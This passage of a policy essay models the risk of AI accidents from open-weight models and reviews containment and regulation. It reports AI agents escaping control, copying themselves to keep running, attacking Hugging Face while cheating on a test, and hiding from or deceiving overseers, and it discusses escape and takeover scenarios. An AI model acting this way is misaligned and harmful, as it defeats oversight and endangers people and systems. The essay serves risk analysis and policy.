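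When *P* is small, it is close to *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*), so a hundredfold cut in any of the three factors has about the same effect. Without containment, getting from 86 per cent to 2 per cent would mean cutting the number of followers from 2,000 to 20 or making each one a hundred times less accident-prone. Containment can achieve the same reduction without any follower changing its behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to concentrate on the leaders if you expect defenders to stop nearly every escaped system, but not if you expect one in ten to get past them.

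Even 2 per cent a year adds up. Over ten years it comes to about 18 per cent, if nothing else changes.

### Shared faults and a reckless few

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could show that their systems are safe, considers the same kind of formula for many AI systems inside one company and rejects it. One reason is that developers learn from failed attempts. If a company catches one system trying to copy its weights to an outside computer, it will probably watch all similar systems more closely. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches any.

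Learning of this kind could also reduce the risk from followers. In the extreme case, the first contained accident would frighten everyone into stopping. The followers' risk would then be the 86 per cent chance that any accident happens, multiplied by the chance that defenders fail to contain the first one. If they have a 50 per cent chance of containing it, the risk is 43 per cent instead of 63. But nobody has the authority to change how 2,000 separate followers run their systems, as a company can with its own, and some followers would never hear about the accident.

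The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because followers download and build on the same base models. Suppose all 2,000 followers use one model. Each year, there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a fault that gives every follower a 10 per cent chance of an accident. Otherwise, it causes no accidents. Each follower's overall chance of an accident is still 0.1 per cent, and the average number of accidents per year is still two. But without containment, the chance of at least one accident in a year falls from 86 per cent to 1 per cent, because accidents happen in only about one year in 100, when about 200 systems escape.

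Defenders who can handle two accidents a year might not be able to handle 200 at once. Copies of the same model might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

If the followers instead used ten base models, each with its own 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one accident would be about 10 per cent. In this version of the calculation, the number of popular base models matters much more than the number of followers. A developer that found the fault before releasing its model could prevent hundreds of accidents. The truth presumably lies between the two versions, because modifiers such as the fraud-software firm add faults of their own.

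The simple model also treats all followers as equally careless. Suppose instead that 1,980 of them have a 0.01 per cent chance of an accident each year and the other 20 have a 9 per cent chance. The average number of accidents is still about two a year, and without containment the chance of at least one is 88 per cent. That chance would fall only to 85 per cent if the 1,980 became perfectly safe, but to 18 per cent if the 20 stopped.

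So it could be enough to restrain a few people, if someone can identify them before the accident. A company that publishes the weights of a very capable model is easy to identify, but a student with a rented server is hard to identify.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Some reckless actors will have thought about the danger and sincerely disagree with everyone else. Such people tend to determine what happens because of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many well-meaning actors can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it.

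In their model, *N* agents are deciding whether to do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a model's weights. All of them want what is best for the world. None of them knows the action's true value, *V*\*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent makes an estimate that equals *V*\* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an agent's error is no larger than *x*. An agent refrains from a harmful action if its error is too small to push the estimate above zero, which has a chance of *F*(−*V*\*). The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

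1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action has a value of −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with 20 it is 97 per cent. If the action is three times as harmful, a single agent makes the mistake about once in 740 cases, but with 2,000 agents, at least one makes it 93 per cent of the time.

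No agent in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average of the agents' estimates gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy farmer who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and Austin reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm".

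The unilateralist's curse fits the release of open weights well. If twenty companies could publish a dangerous model and only one does, that company may have read the same warnings as the others and weighed them honestly. The curse fits the student less well, because the student never made an estimate. Its assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, since developers read one another's arguments and watch what the others release.

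Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, and more than 1 when there are four. But this helps only if the most optimistic agent accepts that it may be wrong, and a developer that publishes weights out of conviction usually thinks the others are wrong.

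*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. Many useful inventions came from people who ignored the majority. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but a weaker reason to ignore it for dangerous open-weight models, because published weights, unlike most past inventions that turned out badly, cannot be withdrawn.

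Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters where society lacks its usual protections against overoptimistic individuals. A researcher who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug, for example, does little harm because later trials are designed to find side effects. Armstrong names three areas where such protections tend to be missing: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. He thinks future AI belongs to all three.

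Armstrong thought that small companies had less reason to worry about the curse than large ones, because governments could more easily regulate small companies' products after the fact. This reasoning fails for open-weight models, because a company of two hundred people can put a model on thousands of computers in a week, and a later ban on the company would not remove those copies.

### Can careful developers contain the others?

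If somebody is almost certain to go ahead, safety depends on whether others can contain the result. Karnofsky calls the choice facing a careful company the deployment problem. A company close to building an extremely powerful system could cause a catastrophe by rushing, but if it waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine is big enough to kill all the runners.

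Karnofsky hopes that, at any given time, the cautious actors together are strong enough to contain the incautious ones. To do this, they must keep building AI systems, or the least careful developers would end up with the strongest ones. Once cautious actors have a system they can trust, they can use it to find and fix security flaws, look for dangerous projects and improve safety research. Widespread use of safe systems would also leave a misaligned one with less money to earn and fewer people to win over.

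Karnofsky does not treat this as the likely outcome. Even if a safe system took only 10 per cent more effort to build than a dangerous one, the situation would still be nerve-racking, because so many developers would have to make the extra effort. Much of the work containment requires also brings in no revenue, so companies can't be expected to do it for commercial reasons alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities), he argues that restraint by the leaders only delays the danger, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Weaker and weaker actors therefore become able to build a system that could destroy the world. He guesses that five other actors will be able to do so two years after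 the first.

For the same reason, a leader can't solve the problem by building only something weak and safe. Yudkowsky says a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The leader would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building a misaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's graphics chips, which is meant only to show how powerful the system would have to be. Yudkowsky calls this a mild overestimate, but argues that no system weak enough to be harmless by default could carry out a pivotal act. Any system that could would be extremely dangerous if it were misaligned.

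Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agree that a leader's own care is not enough to make the world safe, but they differ about what the leader has to do next. In the simple model, Yudkowsky expects *c* to be close to zero for a sufficiently powerful system, which leaves no option except to reduce the number of other developers to zero. Karnofsky thinks *c* could be high while other developers carry on. Many modest measures might together achieve this, even though none of them would be a pivotal act.

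Yudkowsky expects such measures to fail because a highly capable system could kill everyone in a single attack, for instance with microscopic machines designed in secret. If such an attack exists and a follower's system can find it, patched software and vigilant banks would not stop it. But a leader's stronger system would probably have been able to find the same attack months earlier, and might have used the time to prepare a defence. We can't know in advance whether a defence would exist. The argument is strongest for systems far beyond human ability and applies much less to the first dangerous systems that followers build.

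### Is loss of control mainly a problem for the leading companies?

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* takes up the same disagreement over a nearer time frame. It argues that loss of control in open models is at least as severe a risk as loss of control inside the leading companies, and much harder to reduce. Its four objections to the "mainly a labs problem" view all concern whether anyone would keep dangerous models out of followers' hands.

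One commenter, probably Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, works on techniques for developers who want to keep their systems under control. The commenter accepts in a reply that some developers may not use these techniques, but argues that the world is still better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned models, even while others run misaligned ones without safeguards. The controlled models can defend against the misaligned ones, compete with them for resources and do research.

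This is a better defence than the original view. It doesn't require keeping dangerous models from followers forever, so it survives most of the essay's objections. But it claims only that the world would be better off, and such a world may still not be safe. It also assumes that the leading companies control their own models, which is uncertain after the breaches of 2026.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 follow-up by the same author, reports the most common reply from AI researchers: closed models will be so far ahead when it matters most that their owners will easily neutralise any threat from open ones. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He thought, though he was not confident, that a minor company might release an open-weight equivalent of February 2027's best model in 2028. By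 then, he expected, an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military, and would probably discover any terrorists who used the open model to build a biological weapon.

The follow-up objects that this would require something like worldwide surveillance within about two years. No country could impose that on all the others, even if it had the technical means. The follow-up also notes that AI can already give some help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences does not yet exist.

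Kokotajlo and the essay's author largely agree that open models will be about a year behind the leader, but they disagree about how much that gap matters. If AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do most of the research, a year could separate a capable assistant from a system that outclasses every human expert. If progress stays closer to its present pace, the leader's model will be only somewhat better than everyone else's.

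Kokotajlo's example also concerns deliberate misuse. Accidents are easier to defend against in one respect, because a careless owner, unlike a terrorist, normally has no reason to hide. Once somebody reached the student by phone, the student would give permission to switch the agent off. But an owner who fears blame may keep quiet, and the escaped system may hide even if its owner does not.

### What a stronger defender can and can't do

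Attack and defence are different tasks, so a stronger system does not automatically win. In *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, Shlegeris argues that giving weak actors more power to do harm is a huge problem only if AI does not also greatly strengthen defenders. The argument is about misuse, but it applies equally to an escaped system that does the harm by itself.

In computer security, AI helps both attackers and defenders. A defender with the best model can search its own software for flaws before anyone else does. But it then has to get the repair to every user, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox attacks this way, and a better model for the defenders would not have protected users unless the update had also reached them faster.

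Biology is probably worse for defenders. A new pathogen can spread by itself, while a vaccine must be designed, tested and manufactured before it reaches billions of people. A stronger AI might shorten the design stage to days, but testing and manufacturing would still take time.

The value of *c* depends heavily on the area where defences are weakest. Suppose that defenders stop 99.9 per cent of attacks through computer networks but only half of biological attacks, and that one escaped system in ten attempts a biological attack. Defenders would then contain about 95 per cent of escaped systems, and the 2,000 followers would have about a 10 per cent chance per year of an uncontained accident. Almost all of that risk would come from biological attacks. A system that understood the defences would have a reason to choose a biological attack, and if every escaped system did so, containment would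 fall to 50 per cent and the yearly risk would rise to 63 per cent.

The speed of these attacks is another difficulty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running code on its servers within a day of finding working passwords, and the company took about two more days to cut them off. In Palisade's test, an agent and its copies reached three more machines in under three hours. A defending AI could respond as quickly, but only if people let it act without waiting for approval. Few organisations would give a system that much freedom over their networks, and the events of 2026 give them good reason to be cautious.

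Defenders also have to obey the law. An escaped agent can break into a server in another country, while a company that wants to remove it needs the owner's permission or a government's help. A country that sent its own AI into foreign computers might itself be accused of an attack.

Defenders' greater computing power helps more against some threats than others. Another comment on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* points out that open weights give weak actors a capable model but not the computing power to run it at scale. An escaped copy of Kimi K3 would need about sixteen data-centre chips, while a leading company could run thousands of copies of a better model. That is a great advantage against a system that has to earn money, spread and outmanoeuvre its opponents, but it is little help against a single act that needs hardly any computing. A further comment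 notes that producing clear instructions for a dangerous weapon takes a trivial amount of computing power.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) concludes that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios. The reasons include the attacker's advantage, limited resources and people's reluctance to trust even a good AGI. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, and suggests that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

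Byrnes's conclusion seems too pessimistic about the first dangerous systems in followers' hands. These systems would still need money, chips and other people's computers, and each of these gives defenders a chance to notice them. The conclusion is more convincing for systems that no longer need these resources, or that can do irreversible damage before they need them.

### Escaped systems that are too weak to win

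The first systems to escape from careless owners might be able to do serious harm but not to defeat a determined response. One view is that a misaligned system would recognise this and behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so defenders would get no warning.

Some systems may act too early. A developer may replace a model within months, so a model with the goal of preserving itself or its aims might act on a poor chance of success because waiting could leave it with none. It might also overestimate its abilities. Or its goal might be much smaller than control of the world. The student's agent, for example, copied itself to keep a web shop running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and their activity was conspicuous enough to get them caught.

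Defenders can study early failures like these, repair the weaknesses they exposed and use them to persuade others that the danger is real. Followers may be a good source of such warnings because they have weaker systems than the leaders and are less likely to detect a problem before the system acts. If the first accident came from a follower, defenders would have better systems than the one that caused it.

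The warning may not have much effect, however. In a 2024 post quoted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Shlegeris doubted that AI developers would slow down even if one of them caught its models trying to escape. Experts had failed to agree on what a Californian AI bill said, so Shlegeris saw little hope that they would quickly agree on something far more confusing. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, but other developers continued to publish weights.

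Lessons from weak systems may also not apply to stronger ones. *AGI Ruin* argues that some problems, including a system's ability to deceive developers about its aims, will appear only in much more capable systems. Defenders who had contained twenty clumsy escapes might be overconfident about the next one, because they would have estimated *c* in the simple model from systems that were easy to contain.

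A weak system that escapes is also a concern, because if it stayed hidden for six months, it could move its memory and instruction files to a newer open-weight model and become more capable without doing any research of its own. The new model might not share the old one's aims, but it would read them in the agent's files. Nobody has seen an agent do this, and paying for chips for six months would be hard.

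### How long the danger lasts

Containment improves with preparation, so what matters is whether defenders are ready when followers obtain a dangerous capability. Let *L* be the lead time, the number of months between the capability appearing at the frontier and followers obtaining it. Let *D* be the number of months defenders need, counted from the same day. If *D* is longer than *L*, the world is exposed for

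*D* − *L* months.

If *D* is shorter, defenders are ready before followers have the capability, and the exposed period is zero.

The next table uses the simple model to show how much this matters. It assumes that the 2,000 followers have the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an accident, that *L* is six months, and that defenders can contain nothing until they are ready.

| Months defenders need (*D*) | Exposed period | Chance of at least one uncontained accident in that period |
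|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 7 | 1 month | 15% |
| 9 | 3 months | 39% |
| 18 | 12 months | 86% |

*Illustrative figures.*

If defenders could contain 99 per cent of accidents once they were ready, three months of exposure before then would carry as much risk as the following 25 years. A small change in either *L* or *D* could therefore matter more than a large improvement in the eventual defences. Toner calls the lead time an adaptation buffer when defenders use it to prepare.

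*D* includes the time before defenders learn that the capability exists. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can start protecting its own systems at once, but hospitals, banks and volunteer software maintainers can't start until somebody tells them. If preparation takes five months and the company keeps the discovery quiet for three, *D* is eight months, and a lead time of six months is no longer enough.

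The time needed to put a defence in place also varies, so the same lead time can be enough for one threat and far too short for another. A cloud company might repair its servers in days, while a hospital might use the same vulnerable equipment for years because replacing it is expensive. Worldwide surveillance, which Kokotajlo's argument seems to need, would take even longer unless superintelligent systems really could set it up in weeks or months.

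Published estimates of how far followers are behind start from a model's public release, so they do not determine the value of *L*. The true lead time is longer for defenders inside the company, but not for anyone who first heard of the model at its release.

*L* could also be shorter because models can gain abilities after their release. A comment on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply fine-tune it on a thousand worked examples to reason through problems at length, which nobody had known how to do when it came out. If the next dangerous ability spreads in the same way, followers may get it by applying a new training method to a model they already have, and a ban on new releases would come too late to prevent that.

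Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Whether that leads to a period when systems are exposed to attack depends on how much vulnerable software people can fix before then.

The formula treats each capability separately, but new ones keep arriving. If a new dangerous capability reached the frontier every six months, and defenders always needed six months more than the lead time, each exposed period would begin as the previous one ended. The world would never be fully prepared, even though defenders dealt with every threat within a year.

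## How much do rules for leading developers cover?

Defenders have less to contain if developers check their models before releasing them, so it matters which developers the law requires to do this. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union's rules cover more developers behind the frontier, but not most hobbyists or people who modify existing models.

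### How the American laws choose whom to bind

All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", or a "large frontier developer" if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions come from California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the other two states copied them almost word for word.

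Most duties in SB 53 apply only above both thresholds. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded even the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act also has a location requirement. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, wherever the company is based. Deploying includes letting others copy or modify a model, so the law probably covers a Beijing company that publishes weights on a site New Yorkers use, though collecting a fine from that company would be hard.

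SB 53 leaves out smaller companies behind the frontier because California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening them. But the legislators also wrote into the law that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that another law might then be needed.

SB 53's review process is unlikely to close this gap. A state department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the stated aim is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier. If the compute threshold rises as the frontier advances, the law could stop covering a model that is still as dangerous as before.

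### What a covered company has to do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders contributed to them.

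These duties cover accidents as well as misuse. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The states' rules differ mainly in deadlines and enforcement. The other two states' rules are in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

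| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing of company details with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

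*In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.*

None of the laws sets a minimum level of care. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, under SB 53, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version. The amended New York law and the Illinois law allow the same. Illinois's auditors will examine whether a company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but the law gives them no standard for judging whether the company's precautions are sufficient.

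The reporting duty is also narrow. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently involved none of these. It could still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That category excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to produce hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualifies.

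A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must report critical incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. But in all three states the fines for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the hypothetical company of two hundred people could train an enormous model and skip its reports without being fined.

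### Open weights and modifiers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no revenue threshold and sets its main compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Developers of general-purpose models below that level mostly have to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model above that level poses "systemic risk", so its developer must also test it, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

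These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Foreign companies that place their models on the EU market have the same duties.

A developer that publishes its weights under a genuinely open licence is exempt from much of the required documentation, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. A powerful open-weight model therefore needs the same testing as a closed one, though its developer can do less after release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor, and steers them towards safeguards and clear documentation before release.

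The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also cover developers who modify existing models. Such a developer becomes the legal provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If only the original developer knows that figure, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

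Almost no fine-tuning comes close. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of its model, gives 104 billion active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. Suppose the fraud-software firm fine-tuned K3 on its four thousand answers, at 500 tokens each. One pass through those two million tokens would take

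6 × 104 billion × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The firm would have to do over two million times as much training to count as a provider. The test measures how much training a modifier did, which is a poor guide to how much the model changed. Betley's team, for instance, made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on only 6,000 examples.

### Five actors and their duties

The next table shows how these rules apply to five cases. It covers only duties attached to general-purpose models. Other parts of the AI Act regulate particular uses, such as recruitment, and ordinary liability law applies to everyone.

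| Actor | The three American laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A leading American company | All duties | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
| Moonshot, releasing Kimi K3 | Probably few or none | Probably all duties, including those for systemic risk |
| A start-up that fine-tunes K3 | None | None, unless it uses a third of the original compute |
| A hobbyist running an agent | None | None |
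| A platform hosting modified models | None | None for models that others upload |

It is unclear which thresholds Moonshot's K3 reaches because the company's description of the model does not state its training compute. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would reach the American threshold after training on about 160 trillion tokens and the European one after about 16 trillion. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so K3 is probably above the European threshold and well below the American one, although heavy use of reinforcement learning could raise its total compute considerably.

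Low revenue could exclude a company even if its model were large enough. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the American threshold. So a model that can attack poorly defended business networks may be outside all three state laws, and a company that makes such models may be too small for most of the laws' duties to apply.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover the start-up because they count only the computing power a developer has itself used. The wording of Illinois's law is less explicit, but a court would probably read it the same way. If fine-tuning gives K3 worse aims, these laws don't require anyone to test the modified model.

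The hobbyist doesn't train any models, so laws about training don't apply. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but no one would have to report it if the student's agent escaped. If the agent ran on a model below the compute threshold, its escape would not meet the legal definition of an incident.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out hosting platforms by design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that both place obligations only on model developers, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group on frontier models instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Even SB 1047 was aimed at rented computing power rather than at sites that host model downloads.

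### The case for a duty at the point of release

A rule for leading developers can protect people from the student's agent even if it doesn't apply to the student. Few organisations can train a capable base model, and everyone else builds on what they release. According to Fortune (2026), the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and the AI developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its training data. If Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had to find and fix a fault before publishing a model, all of these companies and every hobbyist who downloaded the model would benefit.

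This is also much easier to enforce than rules for thousands of users, because a regulator can watch a dozen developers, and each has to make only one decision per model, at a known time.

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, works this idea into a proposal for tiered release. Government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, would set risk thresholds and ways of testing for them. Developers would apply the tests before each release, and the more dangerous a model proved to be, the less open its release would be:

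- Most models would remain free for anyone to download, including many that are already public.
- For a model above a safety threshold that still has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank approve each applicant.
- Other researchers could work with such a model in a sandbox, without obtaining its weights.
- A model that is unsafe under any of these arrangements would stay unreleased.

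The researchers accept that the last rule could leave most of the world without access to some models. They would like formal international standards but think these would take too long, so they want the safety institutes to start with shared tests.

The proposal's main advantage over the state laws is that its limits depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on the size of the company, so a small developer with a dangerous model would face the same limits as a large one. The limits would also start before release, when the developer can still change its mind.

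*Beyond the Binary* deals less well with accidents. The tests it describes concern threats such as cyberattacks and new pathogens, and its vetting is meant to keep out people who might misuse or leak a model. A well-meaning researcher with good credentials could pass the vetting and still lose control of an agent. To prevent accidents, a release test would also have to check how the model behaves as an agent over many steps, and whether it still behaves well after the kinds of fine-tuning ordinary customers do. The paper notes that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without anyone noticing, but it treats this mainly as a topic for research.

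The upper tiers can also deny access, because they can block a model's release and so keep it from careful and careless users alike. A duty that only requires developers to test and publish leaves every user free to download the model.

Rules for leading developers can help even if no developer behind them obeys the rules, because they can give defenders more time. If a leading company has to disclose a dangerous capability when it releases a model, hospitals and banks can start preparing months before an open-weight model has the same capability. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. But these summaries are confidential, so they help only if officials act on them or pass on a warning.

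### One supplier outside the rules

All of this depends on covering every developer whose models people might use. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example of differing standards. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. By July, DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. R1 may have been less dangerous, since those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, but Anthropic's precautions did not limit what DeepSeek could publish.

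Users can also respond to rules by switching models. In the earlier example, 2,000 followers are spread evenly over ten base models and have two accidents a year on average. If rules make nine of the models faultless and everyone keeps their current model, the average falls to 0.2. But if all the users move to the tenth model, perhaps because it is cheaper or refuses less, the average returns to two. The accidents would also happen all at once, as in the earlier case where every follower used the same model.

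In practice, only some users would switch, and testing does not necessarily make a model worse for users. But a rule that bans a popular model or delays it for months gives them a strong reason to look for another.

The success of models that the rules don't cover also makes the rules harder to pass. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how K3 strengthened the position of David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, who warns against "bureaucratic controls" on American AI. Opponents of regulation can cite each strong Chinese release as a reason not to slow American companies down, even with rules that might have made those companies' models safer.

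Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more followers, but some developers need far less compute than others to build equally capable models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that companies with less compute can partly compensate by using it more efficiently. A threshold low enough to cover the most efficient followers would also cover many harmless models. Testing what a model can do, as in the tiered proposal, avoids this problem, but somebody has to run the test before the developer publishes the weights.

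The hardest problem for any release rule is timing, because nobody can recall published weights. A fine may make Moonshot more careful with its next release, but it does nothing about the weights already published. The rule has to work the first time for every developer with a sufficiently dangerous model, including developers in countries that never adopted it.

### Would followers copy the leaders?

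Rules for leading developers could still influence other developers who come to see the leaders' precautions as normal, but the clearest test so far was discouraging. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and tried fine-tuning it for harmful uses before releasing it. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

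That happened before any of the three state laws was in force, so it shows only that one company's voluntary example was too weak. A legal duty might do more, because it lasts longer than one company's policy and produces a steady supply of published frameworks that a small developer can copy at almost no cost. Business customers might also start to expect such frameworks. If Cursor and DoorDash asked Moonshot for the kind of risk assessment that American developers have to publish, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to produce one.

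If rules for frontier developers also set norms for other developers, the share of models with safety results at launch should rise among developers below the American thresholds, especially after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. This would be the easiest evidence to collect. SemiAnalysis found that very few Chinese models have published safety results, and even fewer had them by launch.

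A rise could have other explanations, however. The Hugging Face attack gave every developer a reason to be more careful, whatever the law required. A Chinese company might also publish an assessment because the EU obliges it to, rather than because it is copying a norm. The most informative cases would be small developers that neither the American nor the European rules on catastrophic risk cover. It would also help to compare what they publish about catastrophic risks with what they publish about matters the frontier laws ignore, such as copyright.

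Developers can also improve their documents without changing their conduct. Better evidence would be a precaution that burdens the developer, such as testing a model after hostile fine-tuning, holding back weights because of the results or paying outsiders to look for misaligned behaviour. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3's weights for safety work is the best example so far, but it is a single case and Z.ai may have had reasons unrelated to American law. The evidence would be stronger if several followers did the same, said they were following the leaders' practices and kept to them when a rival released first.

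## What would it take to deny careless actors access?

Rules for developers don't stop other people from downloading and altering the models those developers publish. Access denial prevents most people from getting either the model or the hardware it needs. The measures range in severity from companies not publishing their weights to police searching private computers for copies.

### Withholding the weights

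A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model. The student could still run the web shop on it, but the developer would monitor its use. The fraud-software firm could fine-tune the model only through the developer's service, where the developer could test the result. Accidents would still happen, since Betley's team made GPT-4o misaligned through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A careless follower with its own weights would be unaffected.

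Denying careless actors access would require every one of a small number of developers to cooperate. According to Axios, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the US government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. But American regulators can't directly control what a Chinese company publishes.

The early-2025 essay that criticised the "mainly a labs problem" view argues that a ban on powerful open models would have to be global. If some countries allowed the models, people there would keep using them, and companies from elsewhere would open subsidiaries there. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia would probably all have to take part, and they would need to have the ban in place within the lead time, which the essay puts at less than a year.

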